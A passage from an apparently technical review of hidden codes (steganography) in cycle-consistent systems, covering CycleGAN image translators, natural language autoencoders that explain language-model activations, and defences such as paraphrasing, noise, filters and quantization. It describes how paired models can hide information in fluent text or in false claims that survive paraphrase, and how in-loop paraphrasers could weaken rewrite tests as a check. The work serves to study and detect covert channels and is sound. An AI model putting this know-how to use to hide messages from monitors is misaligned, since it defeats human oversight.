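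CycleGAN's loss ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ rewards F for producing maps that make G output a chosen photograph, so F is in effect trained to generate adversarial examples. In an ordinary attack the target network stays fixed, but here G is trained together with F to recover the photograph. To turn a barely visible pattern into a clearly visible tree, G has to amplify small differences, which also amplifies random noise. G's sensitivity to noise is therefore largely a by-product of its ability to decode the hidden pattern.

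Chu and colleagues say the pressure to hide information comes from the difference in entropy between photographs and maps. They suggest adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels, where F could store the extra detail openly. This would reduce the incentive to hide information in the visible map, whereas noise only makes hiding harder. They leave the experiment for future work.

### A round trip through English

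Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built a similar loop with text in the middle, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The loop starts with an activation, a long list of numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. A model called the verbalizer writes a short English explanation of the activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the method as a way to find out what a model represents internally but leaves out of its output, such as a suspicion that it is undergoing a safety test. If the verbalizer's wording carried hidden information, the reconstruction could be good even though the explanation misled its human readers.

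Let h be the activation, scaled to length one, z the explanation, and R(z) the reconstruction. Training minimizes the average squared error:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guesses the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their systems for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

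The method resembles CycleGAN so closely that an independent version, Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), is named after cycle consistency. Chalnev found that the descriptions were often plausible but very lossy, and were usually closer to guesses about the surrounding text than to good descriptions of the activation.

The loss does not require the explanation to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. CycleGAN used discriminators to keep its maps looking like maps, while here two other measures keep the text looking like English. Before the joint training, the researchers fine-tuned both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source texts. This "warm start" alone typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. During joint training, a penalty grows as the verbalizer's word choices drift from what they were after the warm start. Šekrst and Geld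 (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that the fluent English comes from these two measures and not from the reconstruction objective.

Early runs without the warm start support this. In some, the text became gibberish while the FVE kept rising, so the pair could communicate in a form that people could not read. The explanations also have room for a code. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), 500 tokens could hold up to about 8,300 bits. Fluent English uses only part of that capacity, but it still allows many choices between equivalent wordings.

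### Rewriting the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the wording of the verbalizer's explanations contained a hidden code by rewriting them before passing them to the reconstructor. They shuffled the bullet points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. Each change caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drop did not grow during training. They concluded there was little evidence of steganography.

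Two harsher rewrites lowered the FVE substantially, and the drop may have grown late in training. One removed contradictory claims to make the explanation coherent, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. Both removed content as well as wording, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not count the drop as clear evidence of a hidden code. That is a fair reading, but it leaves open what the contradictory claims contributed. The reconstructor may have been using both of two incompatible statements, even though a human reader would discard one.

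In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) repeated this kind of test on a publicly released system for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The score in the table measures how closely the reconstruction's direction matches that of the true activation. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the match is no better than with an unrelated activation.

| Change to the explanation | Score |
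|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

These results are almost the reverse of CycleGAN's. Paraphrasing preserved 89 percent of the score, while removing the words that carry the meaning eliminated nearly all of the score. The synonym test would have badly damaged a code made of synonym choices, so most of the useful information must lie elsewhere. Dingeto attributes the score to the gist of the text.

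The 11 percent loss from paraphrasing may come partly from a code in the wording, partly from small changes in meaning, and partly from the reconstructor's unfamiliarity with the new style. One of Dingeto's controls suggests that unfamiliarity can matter a great deal. The reconstructor scored only 0.27 when it received the original passage instead of an explanation. But the target model had computed the activation from that passage, so the passage must contain at least as much information about the activation as an explanation does. Dingeto attributes only part of this gap to the reconstructor's specialization in explanation-style text.

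Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found an even smaller effect when an uninvolved model rewrote the explanations from one released system. On a scale where 0 percent is the original explanation and 100 percent is an explanation of a different activation, the rewrites scored 2.1 percent. Denamganaï concluded that the pair had not developed private conventions in its wording. The difference from Dingeto's 11 percent may come from the choice of texts, paraphraser or scoring method.

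Small losses like these rule out a code in the wording that carries most of the information used for reconstruction, but a small payload could still be present because reconstruction scores are an insensitive measure of information. Suppose an activation behaved like 1,000 independent Gaussian values with equal spread. The information-theoretic minimum would then be ½ log₂(1/(1 − FVE)) bits per value, or 1,000 bits in total for an FVE of 0.75 and about 972 for an FVE of 0.74. A drop of 0.01 could therefore correspond to a loss of about 28 bits and still easily be mistaken for experimental noise. Real activations do not have equal spreads, so the number of bits lost for a given drop in FVE will differ. A payload unrelated to the activation might not affect the score at all.

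### Codes in the claims themselves

In small artificial systems, Dingeto found codes in the content of the explanations, where paraphrasing cannot remove them. The target models processed short stories that a program had generated from templates, so the true content of every story was known. Each story had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the model had processed the first three but before it reached the activity or the ending.

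In one example the story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The explanation put Mia at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94. When Dingeto changed the false word "market" to another place, the score fell by 0.10, and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11. Changing the correct name "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor evidently used "market" and "mirror" as code words for something about the activation. The activity in the explanation, "paint", also affected the score, although the activation could not contain the story's activity, which came later. The pair had used this otherwise empty slot in the sentence as extra space for its code.

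Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. Dingeto exposed them by replacing the reconstructor with a separately trained one that had never seen this verbalizer's explanations. Between 53 and 89 percent of the claims in coded slots affected the score with the original reconstructor, but only 8 to 23 percent did with the replacement. True claims kept their effect. They should have lost influence too if the replacement were simply worse at using explanations.

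It is less clear whether full-sized systems do anything similar, but they produce enough false claims to make it possible. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the source text failed to support, or contradicted, more than 75 percent of the claims from each of four released systems. In one example, the source gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an explanation of the activation gives several wrong names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These look rather like garbled versions of Grizzell, and a reconstructor might be able to use the resemblance even after paraphrasing, which normally leaves names unchanged.

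Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that false claims related to the topic contributed more to reconstruction than unrelated false claims did. The related claims could contain a code, but they could also just be imprecise. For example, if an explanation names the wrong king from the right dynasty, the reconstructor can still infer the dynasty.

The starting point of training also matters. In an experiment that Lek and colleagues discuss, researchers deliberately gave a Qwen system false summaries for its warm start. After joint training it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a system given normal summaries, but only 0.7 percent of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal system. The false summaries still tended to quote the final word of the source text correctly, and that word may supply much of what the reconstructor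 needs. A version trained on only the last paragraph of each summary reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may have varied with the source text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn. These results don't show which explanation is correct.

The same researchers also ended every warm-start summary with a fixed sentence about destroying Carthage. The sentence disappeared from the explanations within the first 12 percent of the joint training. It carried no information because it never changed, and it took up space in a text of limited length. Such training therefore removes text that does not help the reconstructor, but it creates no comparable pressure to remove false statements that do help.

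Two findings are evidence against a large code in the individual claims of the released systems' explanations. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in the Qwen system's explanations, and only about 2 percent of the changes lowered the score noticeably. Denamganaï compared true accounts with versions that contained a single false claim, and the true account scored higher with the reconstructor only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from chance. With the same reconstructor, the right account scored higher than an account of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. The reconstructor appears to depend much more on broad themes than on single details. But Dingeto warns that the claim-by-claim test is not very sensitive, and a payload spread thinly over many claims could go undetected by both tests.

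A clean result also applies only to the training a system has had so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough optimization would probably push the pair into steganography, though they have not seen this happen after a warm start. Other properties of the text do change with further training. Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw writing quality decline, but found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that every measure of usefulness rose during the first 100 training steps, but some later fell while the reconstruction reward kept improving.

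### Paraphrasers inside the training loop

One proposal, made after Anthropic published its method, would make the rewrite test part of training. A paraphraser would reword each explanation before it reached the reconstructor. The paraphraser would come from a different model family, or would be one of several unrelated models, so that it would not share Claude's habits of expression. A verbalizer that hid information in an unnecessary adjective would then lose reward whenever a paraphraser dropped the adjective. Running a paraphraser should also take little compute compared with training two language models together.

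The proposal includes no experiment, but existing tests give some idea of what to expect. Judging by Dingeto's scores, reconstruction would probably start modestly lower, at about 0.75 instead of 0.84, and might recover as the pair adapts. The paraphrasers would tend to disrupt codes in synonyms, punctuation or the order of points. They would barely affect a code like "market" and "mirror", since any competent paraphraser preserves the place and the object. Training might even encourage such codes, because they would be among the few that still worked.

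Training the pair with a paraphraser in the loop would also make the rewrite test much less useful as a check. A small drop after paraphrasing is informative now because the pair has never trained against a paraphraser. After such training, a small drop would be expected whether the pair had given up hidden codes or moved them into the claims. Testers would then need a different check, such as Dingeto's swap to a separately trained reconstructor.

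## Training image translators with noise or filters in place

The hidden code in CycleGAN's maps broke under faint noise, but training had never rewarded resistance to noise. A defender can disturb the maps from the start of training, so that the second network always rebuilds the photograph from a disturbed map. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers tried this with random noise, rounding, a denoising network and a frequency filter. In several of these experiments, performance on the useful task improved.

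### Why a faint code stops paying off

A simplified example shows how noise changes what the networks learn. Suppose a photograph contains a detail that has no place on a map, such as the shade of a roof. Call it s, and scale it so that its average squared size is 1. The map-making network F hides it by shifting one pixel by a × s, and the rebuilding network G multiplies the shift by g to recover it. With squared error for simplicity, the loss is

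(ga − 1)²

G can bring this to zero for any a by setting g = 1/a, so making the code fainter does not increase the reconstruction error. A fainter code is also harder for the discriminator to detect.

Now add noise of variance σ² to the pixel. The average loss becomes

(ga − 1)² + g²σ²

The new term penalizes G for amplifying the noise along with the code. The best choice of g leaves a loss of σ²/(a² + σ²). If the code is a tenth as strong as the noise, the loss is 0.99, barely below the loss of 1 when G ignores the pixel. The gradient with respect to a is also close to zero when a is small, so even a slight discriminator penalty can outweigh it.

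F can draw the detail visibly, which increases the discriminator penalty, or the networks can drop the detail, which worsens the reconstruction. F can also strengthen the code. Raising a to σ lowers the loss to 0.5. Spreading the code over 100 pixels at a tenth of the noise's strength gives the same loss, because the loss for n pixels is σ²/(na² + σ²), and no single pixel then changes more than before. Noise during training therefore discourages faint codes, but robust codes can still lower the loss if gradient descent can find them.

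Unlike noise, a fixed filter removes certain patterns completely, so a code in those patterns cannot lower the loss. It passes other patterns unchanged, and a code there can be just as faint as without the filter.

### Noise between the two generators

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, added Gaussian noise z to each generated map before G rebuilt the photograph. The training loss for this round trip was

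E ‖G(F(x) + z) − x‖₁

The noise had a standard deviation of about 8 brightness levels out of 256 for maps and video-game scenes, and about 13 for pictures of human figures. The researchers chose the weakest noise that made reconstructions lose details that translation should remove, such as road texture. Chu and colleagues had found that 3 levels were enough to ruin the reconstruction when they tested a CycleGAN that was already trained. The two experiments differ in other ways, but if networks can partly adapt to noise during training, stronger noise would be expected to be necessary.

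Their second defence leaves the map undisturbed and adds a "guess" discriminator, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and has to pick out the reconstruction. An ordinary discriminator never gets a real and a generated image with the same content, which makes small irregularities harder to detect. It is less clear why this would close the covert channel, since a perfect hidden code would produce a perfect reconstruction and leave the discriminator nothing to detect. In these runs the researchers also cut the weight of the cycle loss from 10 to between 1 and 2, which weakens the incentive to hide information.

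To estimate how far G relied on hidden details, they rounded every pixel of the generated map to the nearest colour in the map's palette and measured how much worse the reconstruction became:

RH = average of ‖G(⌊F(x)⌋) − x‖ − ‖G(F(x)) − x‖

Here ⌊ ⌋ stands for the rounding. They call this measure "reconstruction honesty", although a higher value means less honesty. A separate sensitivity score adds up the change in the reconstruction as noise on the map rises from zero to about 26 levels.

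The table gives results for Google's maps and aerial photographs and for 10,000 frames from the game Grand Theft Auto V. Each frame has a label image that colours every pixel by type of object, but training did not use these pairings. Lower values are better in every column.

| Training | Rounding loss (RH), game | Rounding loss (RH), maps | Noise sensitivity, game | Noise sensitivity, maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
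| Standard CycleGAN | 27.4 | 21.8 | 447 | 251 |
| With noise | 9.2 | 12.3 | 94 | 222 |
| With guess discriminator | 11.4 | 7.5 | 213 | 235 |

On the game frames, training with noise cut the rounding loss by two thirds and the sensitivity by almost four fifths. The effect was weaker on the maps, where more than half of the rounding loss remained and sensitivity fell by 12 percent. These remainders are consistent with the capacity formula, which gives a 256 by 256 grey image room for about 730 hidden bits when the hidden signal moves each pixel by one level and the noise is 8 levels.

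The defences slightly improved performance on the useful task. Bashkirova and colleagues measured the overlap between the generated and true labels as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. With noise, this overlap rose from 0.157 to 0.167 on the game frames and from 0.175 to 0.187 on the maps. A network trained on matched pairs reached 0.337 and 0.234. The noise runs on the maps kept the original cycle-loss weights, so they are a fairly clean comparison. On the game frames the weights were cut to 5 and 3, but a standard CycleGAN with such reduced weights translated unreliably, so the reduction alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

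A low rounding loss does not prove that a system has no hidden code. A network trained with noise may cope better with rounding simply because it was trained on disturbed maps. A code strong enough to change a pixel's palette colour would survive the rounding, so the test would miss it. The loss can also be low because the system works badly. UNIT, another image translator, scored 6.4 on the game frames, lower than either defence, but its labels overlapped the true ones by only 0.044.

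It can be hard to tell an ordinary mistake from a visible code. A CycleGAN with the guess discriminator translated a white and green truck by labelling the green parts as vegetation and the white parts as building. G then rebuilt a rough likeness of the truck. Bashkirova and colleagues note that the training set contained no trucks in these colours, and they value the result because people can see what the network did. But the wrong labels also preserved the truck's colours, which a correct label would have lost. The network still hid road markings with the same defence in place.

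Hidden codes also appeared in a task where both kinds of image contained the same amount of information. The networks translated pictures of one computer-generated actor into pictures of another in the same pose. Adding noise during training reduced the translation error from 32.5 to 22.2 and the sensitivity from 6.5 to 1.1. The difference in information between photographs and maps therefore can't be the only cause of hidden codes.

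### Rounding the labels

*Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection into the Latent Segmentation Space* (Löhdefink and Fingscheidt, 2022) compared Gaussian noise with rounding. The system translated German street scenes into labels and back. Unlike CycleGAN, it also learned from correct labels for each image. The first network gave every pixel 20 scores, one per class, and the noise or rounding was applied to these scores before the second network rebuilt the photograph.

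Rounding makes training difficult because its output usually stays the same when the input changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt therefore rounded the scores in the forward pass but computed gradients as if they had not.

In the table, label overlap is a percentage averaged over classes. Reconstruction quality is in decibels, and higher is better for both.

| Disturbance during training | Label overlap | Reconstruction quality |
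|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 25.4 |
| Best Gaussian noise | 42.1 | 25.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits per score | 43.3 | 25.5 |
| Rounding to 2 bits per score | 45.1 | 25.3 |
| Rounding to 1 bit per score | 7.7 | 24.4 |

Rounding to 2 bits gave the best labels. The system began to recognize traffic signs, trucks, buses and trains, which the same labelling network missed completely when it trained without a round trip. The size of the gain is uncertain because the overlap varied between 38.7 and 42.1 across different strengths of Gaussian noise, without a clear pattern, so differences of two or three points may be chance.

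Löhdefink and Fingscheidt infer from the better labels that rounding largely prevented hidden codes. There is reason to doubt this, because the rounded scores could still hold the entire photograph. Twenty scores of 2 bits each can hold 40 bits per pixel, while an ordinary colour pixel takes 24 and choosing one of 20 classes takes only 4.3. Reconstruction quality also hardly fell. Rounding may still have removed the faintest codes and made the others harder to learn.

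The most suggestive result came at 1 bit, where the labels became useless but the reconstruction remained almost as good as before. One explanation is that the pair sacrificed the labels to turn the 20 remaining yes-or-no values per pixel into a strong code for the photograph. The experiment did not test this, and training may have failed for another reason.

### Filters and the missing cell nuclei

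Hidden codes do practical harm when people use a translator to make training data for other networks. In *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, Porav, Musat and Newman (2019) turned daytime street scenes into night scenes to make such data. They placed an image denoiser between the two generators to remove faint, fine-grained patterns. Networks trained on the resulting data labeled street scenes better than networks trained on data from a standard CycleGAN or two other translators.

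Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, compared such methods on microscope images of cell nuclei. Labelling nuclei by hand is slow, so they drew random ellipses as artificial masks to mark where nuclei should be, and trained a CycleGAN to turn the masks into realistic images. They then trained another network on these images to find nuclei.

In the standard CycleGAN, the first generator often left nuclei out. One generated image showed a single nucleus, yet the second generator recovered almost the whole original mask from it. The discriminator did not prevent this, because an image with fewer nuclei still looks realistic.

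Utz and colleagues put a low-pass filter between the generators. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which also underlies JPEG compression and writes an image as a weighted sum of wave patterns:

cos(π(2x + 1)i / 2N) × cos(π(2y + 1)j / 2M)

Here x and y give the pixel's position in an image of N by M pixels, and larger values of i and j mean finer patterns. The filter sets the weights of the finest half of the patterns to zero and turns the rest back into an image. It acts only on the images that the second generator receives for the cycle loss. The discriminators still receive the unfiltered images.

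The researchers trained each version three times and tested the nucleus finder on real microscope images from two public collections. The scores below combine precision, the share of reported nuclei that were real, with recall, the share of real nuclei that the network found. A match required an overlap of at least 0.5, or 0.75 in the stricter test.

| Method | Varied collection, 0.5 | Varied collection, 0.75 | Uniform collection, 0.5 | Uniform collection, 0.75 |
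|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CycleGAN | 68.6 | 43.3 | 92.1 | 77.3 |
| Low-pass filter | 74.0 | 67.4 | 94.1 | 85.7 |
| Denoiser | 74.7 | 62.4 | 90.3 | 82.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.3 | 44.5 | 79.1 | 61.1 |

The filter beat the standard CycleGAN in all four tests, with the largest gain in the strict test on the varied collection. Utz and colleagues think the gains on the uniform collection were smaller because simpler images led to less hidden information.

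In the looser test on the varied collection, precision rose from 74.3 to 94.0 percent while recall fell slightly. In the stricter test, precision rose from 49.9 to 85.6 percent and recall from 40.2 to 55.6 percent. The nucleus finder learned from generated images paired with the masks that the second generator recovered from them. When the images carried a hidden code, these masks marked nuclei where the image showed only background, so the finder learned to detect nuclei that were not there. With the filter in place, the second generator had to rely mostly on visible nuclei, so its masks matched the images.

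Even with the filter, the first generator did not draw every nucleus in the original mask. But the filter improved the match between the generated image and the recovered mask, which the nucleus finder needed. Noise and filters usually reduce performance somewhat, but here the main loss was in reconstructing the original ellipses, a training objective with no value of its own. Chu and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that preventing hidden codes might push translators towards more meaningful correspondences.

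The low average for Gaussian noise seems to reflect unstable training more than a surviving code. Its scores had standard deviations between 28 and 52 points across the three runs. If one run failed and the other two did equally well, those two would have scored about 72 in the looser test on the varied collection, close to the filter's 74. The recovered masks also matched the generated images, so Utz and colleagues concluded that the noise had removed the hidden code. The denoiser trained more reliably but left part of the code intact, since some recovered masks still contained nuclei that were missing from the images.

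Utz and colleagues found no sign of a hidden code after training with the filter, but their visual check would only reveal fairly large payloads, such as a missing nucleus. The filter leaves untouched about half of the 65,536 wave patterns in a 256 by 256 image, so a code in these coarser patterns could carry a lot of information. Perhaps none developed because coarser changes are easier for the discriminator to detect, but the experiment did not test this.

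### Giving the spare information its own channel

Disturbing the map does not remove the requirement for a perfect reconstruction. In *Augmented CycleGAN*, Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2018) used photographs of shoes and line drawings of their edges to test a design related to the fourth image channel that Chu and colleagues proposed. An encoder compares a photograph with the drawing generated from it and stores what the drawing lacks, such as colour, in a separate code. The second generator receives both the drawing and this code.

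The comparison system had no encoder, and its second generator received random numbers that were supposed to vary the colour and style of the shoe. It produced varied shoes from a real drawing, but when given a drawing that the first generator had made from a shoe, it rebuilt that shoe whatever the random numbers were. The drawing therefore contained hidden information about the shoe that overrode the random numbers. The augmented system produced varied shoes from generated drawings too.

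Almahairi and colleagues then added noise to the generated drawings. Reconstructions from the augmented system degraded less, which suggests that much of the information had moved into the separate code. The design does not prevent the first generator from also hiding information in the drawing.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined a separate channel with noise in *StegoGAN*. They trained a system to turn aerial photographs into maps, using maps with printed place names. The photographs don't show these names, so translators tend to invent names to make their maps look realistic. When a standard CycleGAN translates a map into a photograph and back, it hides the real names in the photograph.

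In StegoGAN, a small network scores each internal feature of the map by how likely it is to have no counterpart in a photograph. Features with high scores, such as place names, go directly to the second generator. The rest are used to make the photograph, and faint noise added to it disrupts any names hidden there. StegoGAN gave nearly correct colours to 75 percent of map pixels, compared with 58 percent for CycleGAN. In a similar test on brain scans of healthy people, the number of pixels falsely showing a tumour fell from 21.9 to 1.1 per 10,000.

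The separate channel needs its own limit, because otherwise the system could send everything through it and the photograph would no longer matter. Wu and colleagues therefore penalized the system for sending too much through the channel. When they removed this penalty in a test on Google's maps, FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, rose from 77 to 271. Designers can also avoid hidden information by dropping the part of the cycle loss that requires the full photograph to be recovered from the map. Wu and colleagues list this among earlier remedies, but it removes one of the constraints that tie the map to the photograph.

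### Diffusion and flow models

All these experiments used translators of CycleGAN's generation, but newer designs still use the cycle loss. *CycleDiff* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds a translator on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The system first estimates the clean image, and the two translation networks then pass their results to each other without noise in between, so the diffusion noise does not act as a defence.

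*UniCycleFlow* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one network for both directions. The network computes how a photograph should change to become a map, and runs that change backwards to turn a map into a photograph. It also has to recover the original pixels from an undisturbed intermediate image. Adding the cycle loss to an otherwise similar version improved the average FID over ten tasks from 62.0 to 55.9, which gives designers a reason to keep the loss.

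For turning aerial photographs into maps, Zhou and colleagues report an FID of 74.5, compared with 382.6 for CycleGAN. The maps look far more like real ones, but FID does not measure whether the network relies on hidden details to rebuild the photograph, and the incentive to hide them remains. A simple first test would be to round the generated maps' colors to the map palette before the network rebuilds the photographs.

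## Autoencoders with noisy or narrow codes

The code inside an ordinary autoencoder does not have to look like anything in particular, unlike the maps in an image translator or the English text used as a code in the systems described earlier. The encoder turns an input x into a short list of numbers z, and the decoder rebuilds x from z. The encoder does best by sending the decoder everything it can, but the designer usually wants z to contain only the main features of x, such as the topic of an article.

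Even a short list of numbers has spare capacity, because each number can take far more values than the task needs. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this capacity a receiver can use. A language model takes in each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, each vector has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 16-bit precision. The researchers froze the model and, for each text, adjusted one vector by gradient descent until the model could predict the text from it.

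The vector supplied about 2,120 bits of information on a passage from a book, or roughly one bit per number in the vector. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B it supplied about 4,870 bits, and the model could predict up to 1,568 tokens with 99 percent accuracy. The vector supplied a similar number of bits for strings of random words, so it was storing the text and the model was not just guessing well.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) required perfect reconstruction and fitted an average of 1,438 tokens into one vector of Llama-3.1-8B. The set of vectors that worked shrank as the text grew longer, which suggests that noise would destroy long payloads first. The model could recite a text from its vector but could not otherwise use the vector, even as a summary. Putting a vector before the passage it encoded lowered the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 62 to 41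 percent, even though the passage was still there.

Both experiments measured capacity using a search that deliberately filled it. According to Kuratov and colleagues, ordinary trained encoders fit only about ten tokens into a vector without loss. Most of the capacity therefore normally goes unused, but nothing in the design prevents its use.

### Noise that makes a code binary

Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2007), in *Semantic Hashing*, wanted codes made of pure bits, so that a computer could use them as memory addresses and find similar documents next to each other. Their autoencoder compressed the counts of 2,000 common words in a document into 128 code units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to a total a and outputs

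σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

which lies between 0 and 1. Without noise, a unit could output 0.412 for one document and 0.413 for another, and the decoder could learn to use the difference.

Salakhutdinov and Hinton added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each total. If the total is 0, noise of one standard deviation in either direction moves the output to 0.02 or 0.98, so the decoder learns almost nothing from it. If the total is 12, the output stays above 0.98 even when the noise lowers the total by two standard deviations. The encoder can therefore get information through reliably only by making the totals strongly positive or strongly negative. After training, most outputs were indeed close to 0 or 1, and the researchers rounded them to exactly 128 bits. (Rounding during training, as Löhdefink and Fingscheidt did with their labels, is simpler and works as well.)

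The argument assumes that tiny differences between outputs do not affect the decoder. Noise limits capacity only if something also limits the strength of the signal, and nothing here limits a. Totals of −20 and −40 would give outputs of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and a decoder that could distinguish them would receive more than one bit per unit despite the noise. The final rounding prevents this.

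Another weakness is that each document kept the same noise values throughout training, so an encoder could in principle learn to cancel them. Salakhutdinov and Hinton replied that this is impossible when the noise values far outnumber the network's adjustable parameters. Their 402,207 Reuters training articles met that condition, with about 51 million noise values and 2.6 million weights. Their smaller collection of 11,314 newsgroup postings had only 1.4 million noise values, too few to meet it. They saw slight overfitting on the newsgroup postings, but the collection's small size alone could have caused that.

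Making the codes binary reduced performance only slightly. The binary codes found relevant documents more accurately than latent semantic analysis, an older method, did with 128 real numbers per document. Rounding those numbers to bits made the older method considerably worse, presumably because it had not been trained to work with rounded values. Even 20-bit codes could narrow the Reuters test articles down to about 2,500 candidates without making the final search less accurate.

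### A penalty on every bit

In a variational autoencoder, the encoder sets the noise itself and training penalizes precision. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every dimension of the code, and the system draws z at random from that bell curve. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It compares the encoder's distribution q(z|x) with a fixed reference p(z), usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one dimension it is

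KL = ½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits.

The average penalty is an upper bound on the information in the code. To see why, let q(z) be the distribution of codes over all inputs, and split the logarithm in the definition of KL:

average of log [q(z|x) / p(z)] = average of log [q(z|x) / q(z)] + average of log [q(z) / p(z)]

The first term on the right is the mutual information I(X;Z), and the second is the KL divergence between q(z) and p(z), which is never negative. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) uses this split to show how much the penalty overstates the information.

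Suppose s is ¼ for every input and the means follow a bell curve with variance 15/16. The codes together then have variance 1 and match the reference, so the second term is zero. The average penalty is ½ ln 16 nats, or 2 bits, which matches Shannon's formula. Now suppose the encoder outputs a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for every input. The penalty is 6.5 bits, even though the code carries no information about the input.

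The bound is useful to a defender because it holds for every decoder and never underestimates the average amount of information sent. A few unusual inputs may still send far more than the bound.

A beta-VAE multiplies the penalty by a factor β, and raising β makes each bit more expensive. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, described the effect as a trade-off between the rate R, which is the average KL penalty, and the distortion D, which is the reconstruction error in the same units. With H as the entropy of the data, they showed that

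H − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R

Training minimizes D + βR, and each value of β gives a point on a curve of rate against distortion. The table shows one model at four settings, trained on small black-and-white images of handwritten digits.

| β | Rate (bits) | Distortion (bits) | Reconstructed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 225 | 7 | Almost every pixel correct |
| 0.15 | 174 | 12 | Right digit in the right style |
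| 1.0 | 9 | 107 | Right digit and stroke width, other details vary |
| 1.1 | 0.0006 | 116 | Unrelated to the input |

The last row is a case of posterior collapse, in which the code carries essentially no information. The decoder was powerful enough to draw convincing digits without it, but an 8 could be reconstructed as a 3. Raising β from 1.0 to 1.1 was enough to cause the collapse, so a defender cannot count on removing information gradually. The collapse is hard to detect from the usual training score, which is the sum of rate and distortion and differs by less than half a bit between the two runs.

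Alemi and colleagues avoided the collapse by training towards a chosen rate. They tested this on data they had made themselves, so they knew the right amount of information was 0.72 bits. Ordinary training produced a code with almost no information, while the targeted version came within a thousandth of a bit of the right amount.

The bound can be loose. In the top row it is 225 bits, but a code cannot carry more information about an image than the entropy of the images, which their best model estimates at 116 bits at most. At least 109 of the 225 bits therefore reflect a poor match between the codes and the reference distribution.

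### A fixed set of code entries

van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, replaced the penalty with a hard limit. In their VQ-VAE, the encoder produces a vector for each position in a grid, and the system swaps each vector for the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The decoder receives only the chosen entries. With 32 by 32 positions and 512 entries, the code holds

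32 × 32 × log₂ 512 = 9,216 bits

A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels takes 393,216 bits, about 43 times as many as its code. The reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. The researchers also compressed frames from a simulated 3D world to 27 bits each. The room layout and much of the texture survived, but the decoder had to fill in the exact pixels.

This limit holds for every image, without any estimate of averages, but only if the code is actually rounded. The researchers also tried a soft version of the rounding that starts as a continuous approximation and hardens during training. When they trained with it from scratch, the decoder always learned to invert the approximation because doing so improved the reconstruction. No quantization took place, so the two networks had got around the limit on their code.

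Posterior collapse is less of a problem here, since sending fewer bits earns no reward, but many codebook entries may go unused. *UMelCodec* (2026) reports that its speech compressor used all 8,192 entries of one codebook but only about 70 percent of one twice as large, which also gave slightly worse sound quality. The nominal limit rose from 13 to 14 bits per code, but the entries in use could carry at most 13.5.

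The number of codebook entries in use can still overstate how much information the codes carry. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) gives an example in which all 10 entries are used, but one is used so often that the effective number is 1.02. Each code then carries 0.03 bits, compared with 3.3 if all entries were used equally. Similarly, the 32-bit document codes in *ISBC* (2026) have an entropy of only 14.2 bits.

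Engineers treat unused codebook entries as waste, and *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports that resetting them improves reconstruction. Further training could bring these entries into use, so it is safer for a defender to rely on the nominal limit, which counts every entry.

### Which information stays in the code

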